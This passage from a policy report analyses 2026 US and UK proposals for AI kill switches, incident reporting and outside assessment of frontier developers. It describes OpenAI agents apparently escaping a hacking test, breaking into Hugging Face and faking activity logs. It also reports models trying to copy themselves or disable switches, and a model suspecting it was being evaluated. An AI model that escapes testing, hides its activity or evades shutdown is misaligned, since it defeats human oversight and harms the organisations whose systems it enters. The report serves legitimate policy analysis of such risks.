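OpenAI would probably have qualified because of its commercial products. The incident caused no deaths and no known damage near $100 million, and there is no public evidence that the agents resisted an instruction to shut down. The incident fits concealment better, because outside reviewers found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Loss of control is arguable. The agents were pursuing the goal their testers had set, a high score on a hacking test, but OpenAI did not intend them to get it by stealing the answers from another company.

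However, all four kinds of incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concluded that a repeat of the agents' breakout would not appear to trigger the emergency power, because the original happened during a test.

The exclusion arguably stopped applying when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's live servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". It treats red-teaming as structured testing that meets extra conditions, including a controlled environment, which suggests that a test can be structured without being controlled. OpenAI could say that its agents were taking such a test throughout, even while they were in Hugging Face's systems.

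A court might accept either reading, though the wording favours OpenAI's. That is a serious defect in a bill that was promoted by citing this incident. Congress could correct it by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects a computer outside the test environment.

Even with that change, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the attack ended a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. An order could still have helped afterwards, since OpenAI took another nine days to shut down the last version of the prototype. OpenAI would also have had to confirm the shutdown and let officials check it.

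### The FRONTIER Act: licensed inspectors and temporary orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is broader. It would turn much of what California, New York and Illinois require into federal law, add a stricter outside assessment, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model.

The duties grow with the size of the developer. Any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish a report when it releases the model. It would also have to report any critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. A large developer, with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework.

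The largest developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending over the same period, would have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. A company can pass an ordinary audit by following a weak framework perfectly. The verifier would report at least every six months and cover models that the company uses only internally. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

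King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far. He prefers licensing verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into a statute, because verifiers can change their methods as models change. They would judge safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability that a model will help kill more than 50 people, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

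The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. An order could apply to particular users, purposes or channels of access.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement and normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company could demand a hearing, with a decision due within 30 days of its application, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supports the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making new findings. Each order would have to state what would end it. Breaking an order could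 cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

These limits address many of the complaints about the June letter. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have stopped Lutnick, because the letter cited foreign military intelligence, which the government could argue is a separate ground from catastrophic risk.

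Courts would have a smaller initial role than under the AI Kill Switch Act. They could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final order replaced it. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end without a judge reviewing it.

For the July incident, the FRONTIER Act has the better reporting rule but also the higher bar for a shutdown. "Loss of control" must be reported even if it happens in a test, so OpenAI might have had to report in late May, when its agents first reached the internet without permission. But the bill does not define the phrase, so OpenAI could have argued that early warnings did not qualify. Officials would have found it hard to justify an emergency order unless they could show that the agents posed a risk far greater than the damage they did.

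The bill also does not require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. The Secretary could order a company to suspend a model even if the company had never had to prove that it could do so.

### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. Trahan had already drawn significant criticism for the draft's three-year preemption of state laws, according to Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that the draft would also give CAISI $300 million. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the draft provides for twice-yearly audits by licensed verifiers, whom it would shield from liability.

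The GW Regulatory Studies Center considers this compulsory outside assessment more demanding than the EU system, in which manufacturers declare their own compliance. The comparison is accurate for software that ranks job applicants, but the difference is smaller for frontier models because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use outside evaluators, with exceptions.

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law on fewer subjects, but with no end date. States could not impose their own transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause is meant to preempt. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could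 also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers under the federal act.

Shutdown orders are not on the list of preempted subjects, so the shutdown power that Newsom's officials proposed in their November report might survive. A court could still find that a state order conflicted with the federal scheme. The report's proposals on 48-hour incident reports and licensed auditors would almost certainly be preempted.

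Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told Gizmodo that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the outside assessments but objected to preemption and to the lack of a route for whistleblowers. The case against preemption is weaker for the new bill than for the June draft, because the new bill includes emergency powers and a judgement of adequacy that no state law contains. But if federal officials stopped enforcing the act, states could no longer respond on these subjects.

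### The other bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the simplest measure. His AI Emergency Button Act would require that any advanced model sold in the United States can be shut down, but would let the company decide when to do so. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it, according to Anews. ITPro reported that Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House eight days later.

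The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on the organisations whose networks agents enter. According to Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), NIST would write standards for listing every agent on a network, verifying who built and runs it, monitoring what it does and cutting off its access. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply the standards when buying and using agents, but they would be voluntary for other organisations. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) presented the bill as a response to the summer's incidents. The bill might help a company notice an intruding agent, but it would put no duty on the developer whose test the agent escaped.

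Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a testing bill almost a year before the break-ins. It would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days and fine companies that did not comply at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest bill, which would ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI.

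| Bill | Main requirements | Who decides | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown capability; incident reports within 15 days | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Shutdown capability for advanced models | The company | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September; House bill introduced on 24 September |
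| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers and 72-hour incident reports; preempts some state laws | The Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Referred to House committees |
| Great American AI Act | Third-party assessment; funding for CAISI; three-year preemption | Licensed verifiers assess developers | Draft published on 4 June; one part became the FRONTIER Act |
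| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for controlling agents, compulsory for federal agencies and contractors | The organisation whose network the agent is on | Introduced in the House on 9 September |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Compulsory federal testing of the most powerful models | The Department of Energy | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Ban on superintelligence; temporary pause in advanced AI development | Congress, through the law itself | Introduced; no vote scheduled in mid-September |

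None of the seven bills had become law by early December. LegiScan's page *FRONTIER Act* listed that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley proposals to advance.

### The arguments over a mandated kill switch

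Opponents doubt that a switch would work when most needed. A capable model might copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch, and developers have already caught models trying all three, according to Semafor. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said a legal minimum could also create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would meet the minimum and stop there instead of competing to be safer.

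Supporters reply that federal law does not require even the minimum, and there is some evidence that companies don't meet it voluntarily. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79 per cent said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, ITPro reported. Kiteworks sells security products, and most of these organisations used AI rather than developing it, but OpenAI was also slow to shut down its own prototype.

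Semafor's objection holds for a model that has escaped with its weights. Shutting down the developer's servers would not stop a copy running elsewhere, and the AI Kill Switch Act, unlike California's vetoed SB 1047, would not require cloud companies to help. A switch could still be useful in the far more common case of a model running only on the servers its developer chose.

A shutdown could also hurt people who depend on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that businesses could lose essential processes overnight if officials acted too aggressively or without clear standards. Smaller companies are more exposed because they often rely on one model. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argued that the mandate would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

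The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring proportionality and listing milder measures, including a move to an earlier version of the model. A hospital that lost the newest model but kept last year's would be much better off than one that lost both. But the bill leaves that protection to the Secretary's discretion, and it should be compulsory. Barlet also thinks clear rules could encourage companies to adopt AI, because uncertainty often deters them more than regulation does.

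Thierer's most serious concern is that the government could abuse a shutdown power. He called a government switch over any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability" and raised First Amendment concerns. His worry has a precedent in the "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010, which its supporters abandoned partly because of fears for free speech. An administration in conflict with an AI company could find a pretext to shut down the company's models, and millions of people would lose a tool they use to read, write and argue.

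Lieu responds that the government has already used export law to take models offline, so Congress should provide "clear authority and process" instead. This is a persuasive case for legislation but a weaker one for the AI Kill Switch Act, which would leave the export power in place and add another. The FRONTIER Act at least tries to close the other routes. Kennedy's bill avoids government abuse by giving officials no power to order a shutdown, but a company would then have to choose to give up its own revenue, possibly while its competitors carried on.

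Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and Rep. Ted Lieu concedes that the bill as written does not affect these models. He says this is because people can change them however they like once they are released (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026, reproducing a CNBC report). The Secretary could take the publication of weights into account when updating the definitions.

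Thierer adds that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so restrictions could put American developers at a disadvantage. He cites commercial drones as a warning, because China came to dominate that market while American companies waited years for approvals. The comparison fits a bill that requires permission before release better than one that requires an off switch. Lieu says the act would not slow model development, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports it, compares it to the brakes that let cars go fast. For a hosted model, the switch itself should cost little compared with training. Fear of an unpredictable government order could cost more, especially if customers began to choose models that no government could turn off.

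*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. This criticism fits the AI Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control, which includes no minimum level of harm. Suppose a company tells an AI customer service agent to resolve complaints, and the agent starts issuing unjustified refunds because that ends conversations quickly. The agent is pursuing a goal nobody intended, so the bill, read literally, would let the Secretary intervene. Only the bill's proportionality requirement would prevent a drastic order.

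A high threshold may force officials to wait until the danger is obvious. The FRONTIER Act has this drawback because it requires a catastrophe to be imminent, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act risks more false alarms. A compromise could let officials order small, temporary restrictions on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence for a complete shutdown.

Paul's objection to Kennedy's bill was also about its scope. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed that a bipartisan committee study superintelligence first. The objection applies less to the AI Kill Switch Act, because a small medical program would fall well below its thresholds. Kennedy rejected the committee as another delay. He called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'*.

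### Outside assessors by agreement

While these bills were pending, two companies voluntarily gave outsiders internal access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

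OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), although the company can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

This is better than testing a finished model for a few weeks before release. Someone inside the company might notice in May that agents are reaching the internet without permission, instead of reading about it in July. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish its findings. The FRONTIER Act would give an assessor a legal right to the company's records and require the assessor to alert the government to an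 imminent catastrophe.

Hawley and Blumenthal had told congressional leaders in September that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The new agreements partly address that criticism because the companies do not control the conclusions. They also let Congress see the FRONTIER Act's central idea tried out before deciding whether to make it compulsory. But the companies chose both the assessors and the terms, and a developer with more to hide can decline to sign.

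### The president and the new Congress

President Trump changed his position several times during the autumn. On 14 September he wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The day before, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election.

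On 4 October the president nevertheless announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that he gave foreign leaders a more mixed message on 19 November, saying that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

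The public was more worried than the president. A Politico poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier found that six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. Lieu's office cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Support for such a capability does little to settle which official should control it or what evidence should be required to use it.

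In the November elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. They take control in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided many votes.

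The change of majority matters less for the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act than for most bills, because both have sponsors from each party, but it does affect who decides which bills get a vote. Solender reported that Lieu had privately proposed to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Preemption may be harder to pass, since Democrats govern the three states whose laws it would displace.

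Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The FRONTIER Act would give the administration a national rule that displaces state laws, which it has wanted since 2025. In return, Trump would have to accept mandatory outside inspection of the largest developers and give up other ways of restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

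## 2024 to 2026: the UK promises a law, rejects a kill switch and seeks narrower powers

No British law lets an official order a frontier developer to test a model, report an escape or shut anything down. Before winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which listed the new government's plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. By December 2026 the government had not introduced the law and was instead adding a clause on AI to a cyber security bill.

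### The law that did not come

In the meantime, regulators apply laws written for other purposes to AI, each in its own field. A minister told the House of Lords in February 2026 that data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules already covered AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For example, if a bank's model rejects loan applicants because of their race, they can sue under equality law. But none of these laws requires a developer to test before release whether its model can hack into a power company.

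Press reports in 2025 gave two main reasons for the delay. Ministers wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, which disliked such rules, and they planned to settle a dispute over AI and copyright in the same bill. That dispute was so bitter that it also delayed a separate data bill, which the two Houses of Parliament sent back and forth. The safety rules, which were fairly narrow and aimed at a few companies, therefore had to wait for a much harder agreement on copyright.

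Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, has not revived the plan. Mondaq does not expect another King's Speech before late 2027, because the current session of Parliament only began in May 2026. The government could introduce a bill sooner, but would have to fit it in among those already announced. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new AI bill because of the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights.

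Ministers have preferred to extend existing laws. In March 2026 the Lords approved a government power to amend the Online Safety Act through regulations to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Peers also voted by 203 to 148, against the government's wishes, to make it an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing whether it might promote terrorism. A minister objected that the offence would apply only to UK-based companies. Baroness Kidron, who proposed it, said the government's alternative "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection", according to de Wolfe in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. Critics made much the same complaint about the clause ministers proposed in October.

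### What AISI's tests have found

AISI, which still tests frontier models only by agreement with their developers, has tracked hacking ability most closely. It measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. That length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five. Doubling every eight months means growing almost threefold in a year, and doubling every five means growing more than fivefold. The strongest models since February have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By December, Parliament had been considering the cyber security bill for over a year, so the models it will apply to are far more capable than those its drafters knew.

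AISI has also studied what it calls cheating, in which a model acts outside its task or breaks rules the testers gave it. More capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, according to Mondaq (2026).

These results are only as reliable as the tests. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

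Suppose, for example, that testers run 500 scenarios and the model behaves well in all of them. If the scenarios are representative, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.6 per cent of similar situations. But at the reported rate, the model would have thought about being tested in 480 of the 500. If its good behaviour in those 480 is no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, the testers have only 20 useful results, and the 95 per cent limit rises to about 14 per cent.

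That is the most pessimistic reading. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and may behave the same either way. The problem is also smaller for tests of ability, because a model that breaks into a server during a test has shown that it can, whatever it suspected. A test in which the model doesn't break in is less informative, since a model that suspects a test might hide what it can do.

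### The September 2026 interruption

AISI also depends on developers to supply the models. In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the institute and given it only to vetted American organisations, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). AISI confirmed part of this in a published letter, writing that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model. Other reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them.

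Accounts differ on who was responsible. Infosecurity Magazine says the Trump administration blocked access for all testing bodies outside the US, while Mondaq says Anthropic decided not to submit the model. Both could be roughly right. The Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models offline in June and kept the option of doing so again, so the company had good reason to comply with even an informal request.

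On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan did not name the others, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The December result shows that AISI was by then also testing an unreleased Anthropic model. Narayan was confident that testing would continue but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

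The UK had no legal power to require access. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to the cyber security bill on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. A statutory right to test would help if a developer was reluctant. It would help less if the US government had told the developer to refuse, because the developer would have to disobey one of the two governments, and the US can stop it from exporting its models. The UK could threaten to keep an untested model off the British market, but in this case British customers could not get the model anyway.

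### A cyber security bill attracts AI amendments

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update rules from 2018 on the computer systems behind essential services such as health, energy and water. Twelve regulators enforce those rules, each in its own sector, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*. The bill would extend the rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

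The government introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* in November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 (UK Parliament, 2025). There was no AI bill, so members who wanted rules on AI tried to add them to this one.

The first attempts were modest. In February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman on technology, proposed that incident reports should mention any new kind of failure involving an autonomous or adaptive system, even if somebody had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026)). In August Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service, to find out whether ministers thought it covered chatbots. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) describes a more ambitious proposal,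 under which regulated AI services would have to prove that they could neither carry out nor support attacks. No general-purpose model could pass such a test, because testers cannot show that a model will never help with an attack.

### Sobel's last-resort powers

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the first shutdown power in May 2026, two months before the break-ins became public. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives and one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, supported his amendment, NC12. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, also supported it.

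The power would cover data centres and the AI systems they run, but only in an "AI security or operational emergency". Under Sobel's text, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- something had compromised one or more of the relevant computer networks;
- an AI system that a data centre used or deployed had caused the problem or contributed to it;
- the result was a catastrophic risk.

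The amendment defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Unlike the American bills, it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. A minister could therefore act before anyone had counted the damage, but a court would have less to check the decision against.

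The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. An operator could reopen a data centre only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. Operators would also need shutdown equipment, regular drills and secure channels for receiving orders. Breaking these rules would be an offence. If a minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing such an offence, or might be about to, officials could themselves close the premises or turn off the systems.

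Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that data centres would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. But the proposal's text only requires officials to give written notice "as soon as reasonably practicable" after they have acted. The notice and the right to go to the High Court apply only when officials act over a suspected offence. In those cases, the court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and award compensation. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order would have to rely on judicial review, the general procedure for challenging government decisions.

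The amendment also covers less than its supporters suggested. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said on X that it would help if someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But a system counts as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or providers of essential services, can use it. A developer's secret prototype would not qualify, even if it had escaped and disabled a hospital network. Data centres that train models would still need the equipment and drills, but the minister would have no power to order their use against the prototype.

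The amendment said only that regulations "may" give a minister these powers, so a government that disliked the idea could have accepted the clause and never made the regulations.

The Commons passed the bill without Sobel's clause. MPs did vote on other amendments that day and rejected, by 255 votes to 77, one that called for a strategy to reduce dependence on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

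### The peers try again, and the government refuses

Most of the summer's break-ins were public by the time the Lords examined the bill in detail in early September. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a shutdown power much like Sobel's. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down as a last resort if there was a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, national security or human life. The power could also extend to closing premises.

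Clement-Jones argued that the government had no clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* quotes him calling the amendment a "democratically accountable means" of stopping a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. Without the amendment, the government would have to rely on the data centre's cooperation in an emergency, or search for an old power that might fit, as the US government did in June.

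The government refused on 11 September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson said companies were responsible for safety and cited the work of AISI, which had just lost access to Anthropic's newest model.

Part of this missed the point, because peers wanted a way to stop a particular system or data centre during an emergency, not to turn off all AI or block a model across the country. The argument about other countries is stronger, since no British minister could shut down servers in Virginia. But if an agent running in a data centre in Slough was disabling a water company's controls, the existence of models abroad would be no reason to leave that one running.

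Ministers were more open to intervention than the statement suggested. A week before the statement, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. The bill already allowed the government to issue directions in national security cases. Amendments that ministers published in August would also let them order essential services to stop using technology from companies they considered a risk. Such an order would stop one customer from using a dangerous system but would not shut the system down.

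In August the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advised organisations to maintain an emergency shutdown capability so that they could "pull the plug" on an AI agent that behaved unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The guidance is not binding and, like the EU's stop-button rule, leaves the decision to shut down an agent with the organisation using it.

Industry was divided. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, supported emergency powers but said in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that they left the UK exposed to an equal danger, that foreign governments and suppliers could cut off services it depends on. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument because Civo sells a British alternative to those suppliers, but the June shutdown and the September dispute both support it.

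An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argued against the power in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. Large organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, so shutting down everything to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent. The article recommends that organisations know which passwords and networks each agent can reach, and be able to withdraw each agent's access separately. Withdrawing one agent's access would be a better response to most incidents than shutting down a whole data centre, but this is a weaker argument against the proposed power itself, which could also be used on a single AI system.

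### The government's own clause

On 12 October Narayan promised to strengthen the bill against "loss-of-control" risks. The government would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and would make sure the serious ones could be properly reviewed. AISI and the NCSC would work on ways to contain autonomous agents. The details would follow discussions with Parliament, technical experts and the operators of essential services, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

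Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Even incident reporting, the most modest measure under consideration, might apply only to the hospitals and utilities that were attacked.

A week later, on 19 October, the government answered part of her criticism by proposing an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The same package allows information to be shared abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. British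 officials could therefore still tell their American and EU counterparts about an incident.

Descriptions of the clause vary widely. Jack Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors AI agents, says it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent (Miller, in *Cyber security*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes much broader discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms, make developers test their models, and penalise those that don't comply.

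The two accounts are compatible if Miller is describing what triggers the power and Smith is describing how far regulations could extend it. In that case, ministers could write a short reporting rule or something close to the European Commission's power to evaluate a model. Parliament can normally approve or reject regulations but not amend them, so members would have little influence over the details.

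The trigger is unclear. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller objects that an organisation cannot lose oversight it never had, and says that many companies have no idea what their agents are doing. On a strict reading, the least careful companies could escape the clause. The regulations could prevent this by defining a loss of oversight to include a failure to establish any.

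Miller says reporting near misses would be voluntary. HelmGuard's monitoring once caught an agent trying to collect secrets from the company's live systems. Its defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident to report. Miller sells this kind of monitoring, but the early warnings OpenAI received in May and June support the argument.

Even a compulsory reporting rule would depend on someone noticing the incidents. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security told Infosecurity Magazine that incidents involving agents often come to light months later, as happened when an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal. He wants any duty to report incidents to come with a duty to monitor agents while they run.

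### Does the clause cover companies anywhere in the world?

Smith's article says the clause would let the government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". That is right in that a foreign headquarters would not exempt a company, but the clause would apply only to companies with a connection to an essential service in the UK.

Smith points out that a developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre uses its AI model. Regulators could give that status to suppliers whose failure might seriously disrupt an essential service. An American developer could well qualify if its model helps balance the electricity network, but probably not if the model only drafts the network company's letters. A developer with no such customers would be outside the regime.

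Smith also says a product built on an open-weight model could bring the model's developer within scope. This is more doubtful, because a company that published its weights two years ago may not know that a British utility is running a copy, and it is hard to see what the company is now supplying to that utility.

Because the clause required a connection to essential services, it probably would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which is not an essential service. The clause would have been much easier to apply if the same agents had entered a British hospital's network, though officials might still have needed to show that OpenAI was a supplier before inspecting the company.

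Enforcing an order against a company with no British staff or property would also be difficult, and would mostly depend on how much the company wanted to sell in the UK. Smith fears that companies would respond by releasing models later. The article cites GovAI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. The UK had no law on frontier models, so other British rules may explain its figure, or companies may launch in their largest market first. The gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU is not large, but it is consistent with some effect from the AI Act.

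The Lords added the clause on AI agents to the bill, and MPs debated it in the last week of November. ITPro still described the bill as "upcoming" on 1 December. Even after the bill becomes law, the clause will have little effect until ministers have consulted industry and written the regulations.

### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Sobel introduced the separate and far stricter Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. The government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to building it, and would work towards an international ban.

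The bill has no compute threshold. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise, get round or otherwise defeat the human authorities responsible. This definition could cover a small but dangerous model. But a developer would have to know what a system could do before building it, and AISI's results show how hard that is to establish even afterwards. The definition might also cover a narrow hacking program that could disable police and military networks, although few people would call that superintelligent.

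Because of these difficulties, officials would probably rely mainly on the rules on precursors. They can count chips and inspect data centres more easily than they can judge whether a future system could defeat the state. These rules could also affect ordinary AI research, which uses the same chips.

*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November. Sobel's bill had no priority from the ballot, so it had to wait behind the ballot bills on the few Fridays set aside for private members' bills. Once time runs out, a single MP can block such a bill by shouting "object". Mondaq thought the bill unlikely to progress much further, and it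 had not become law by December.

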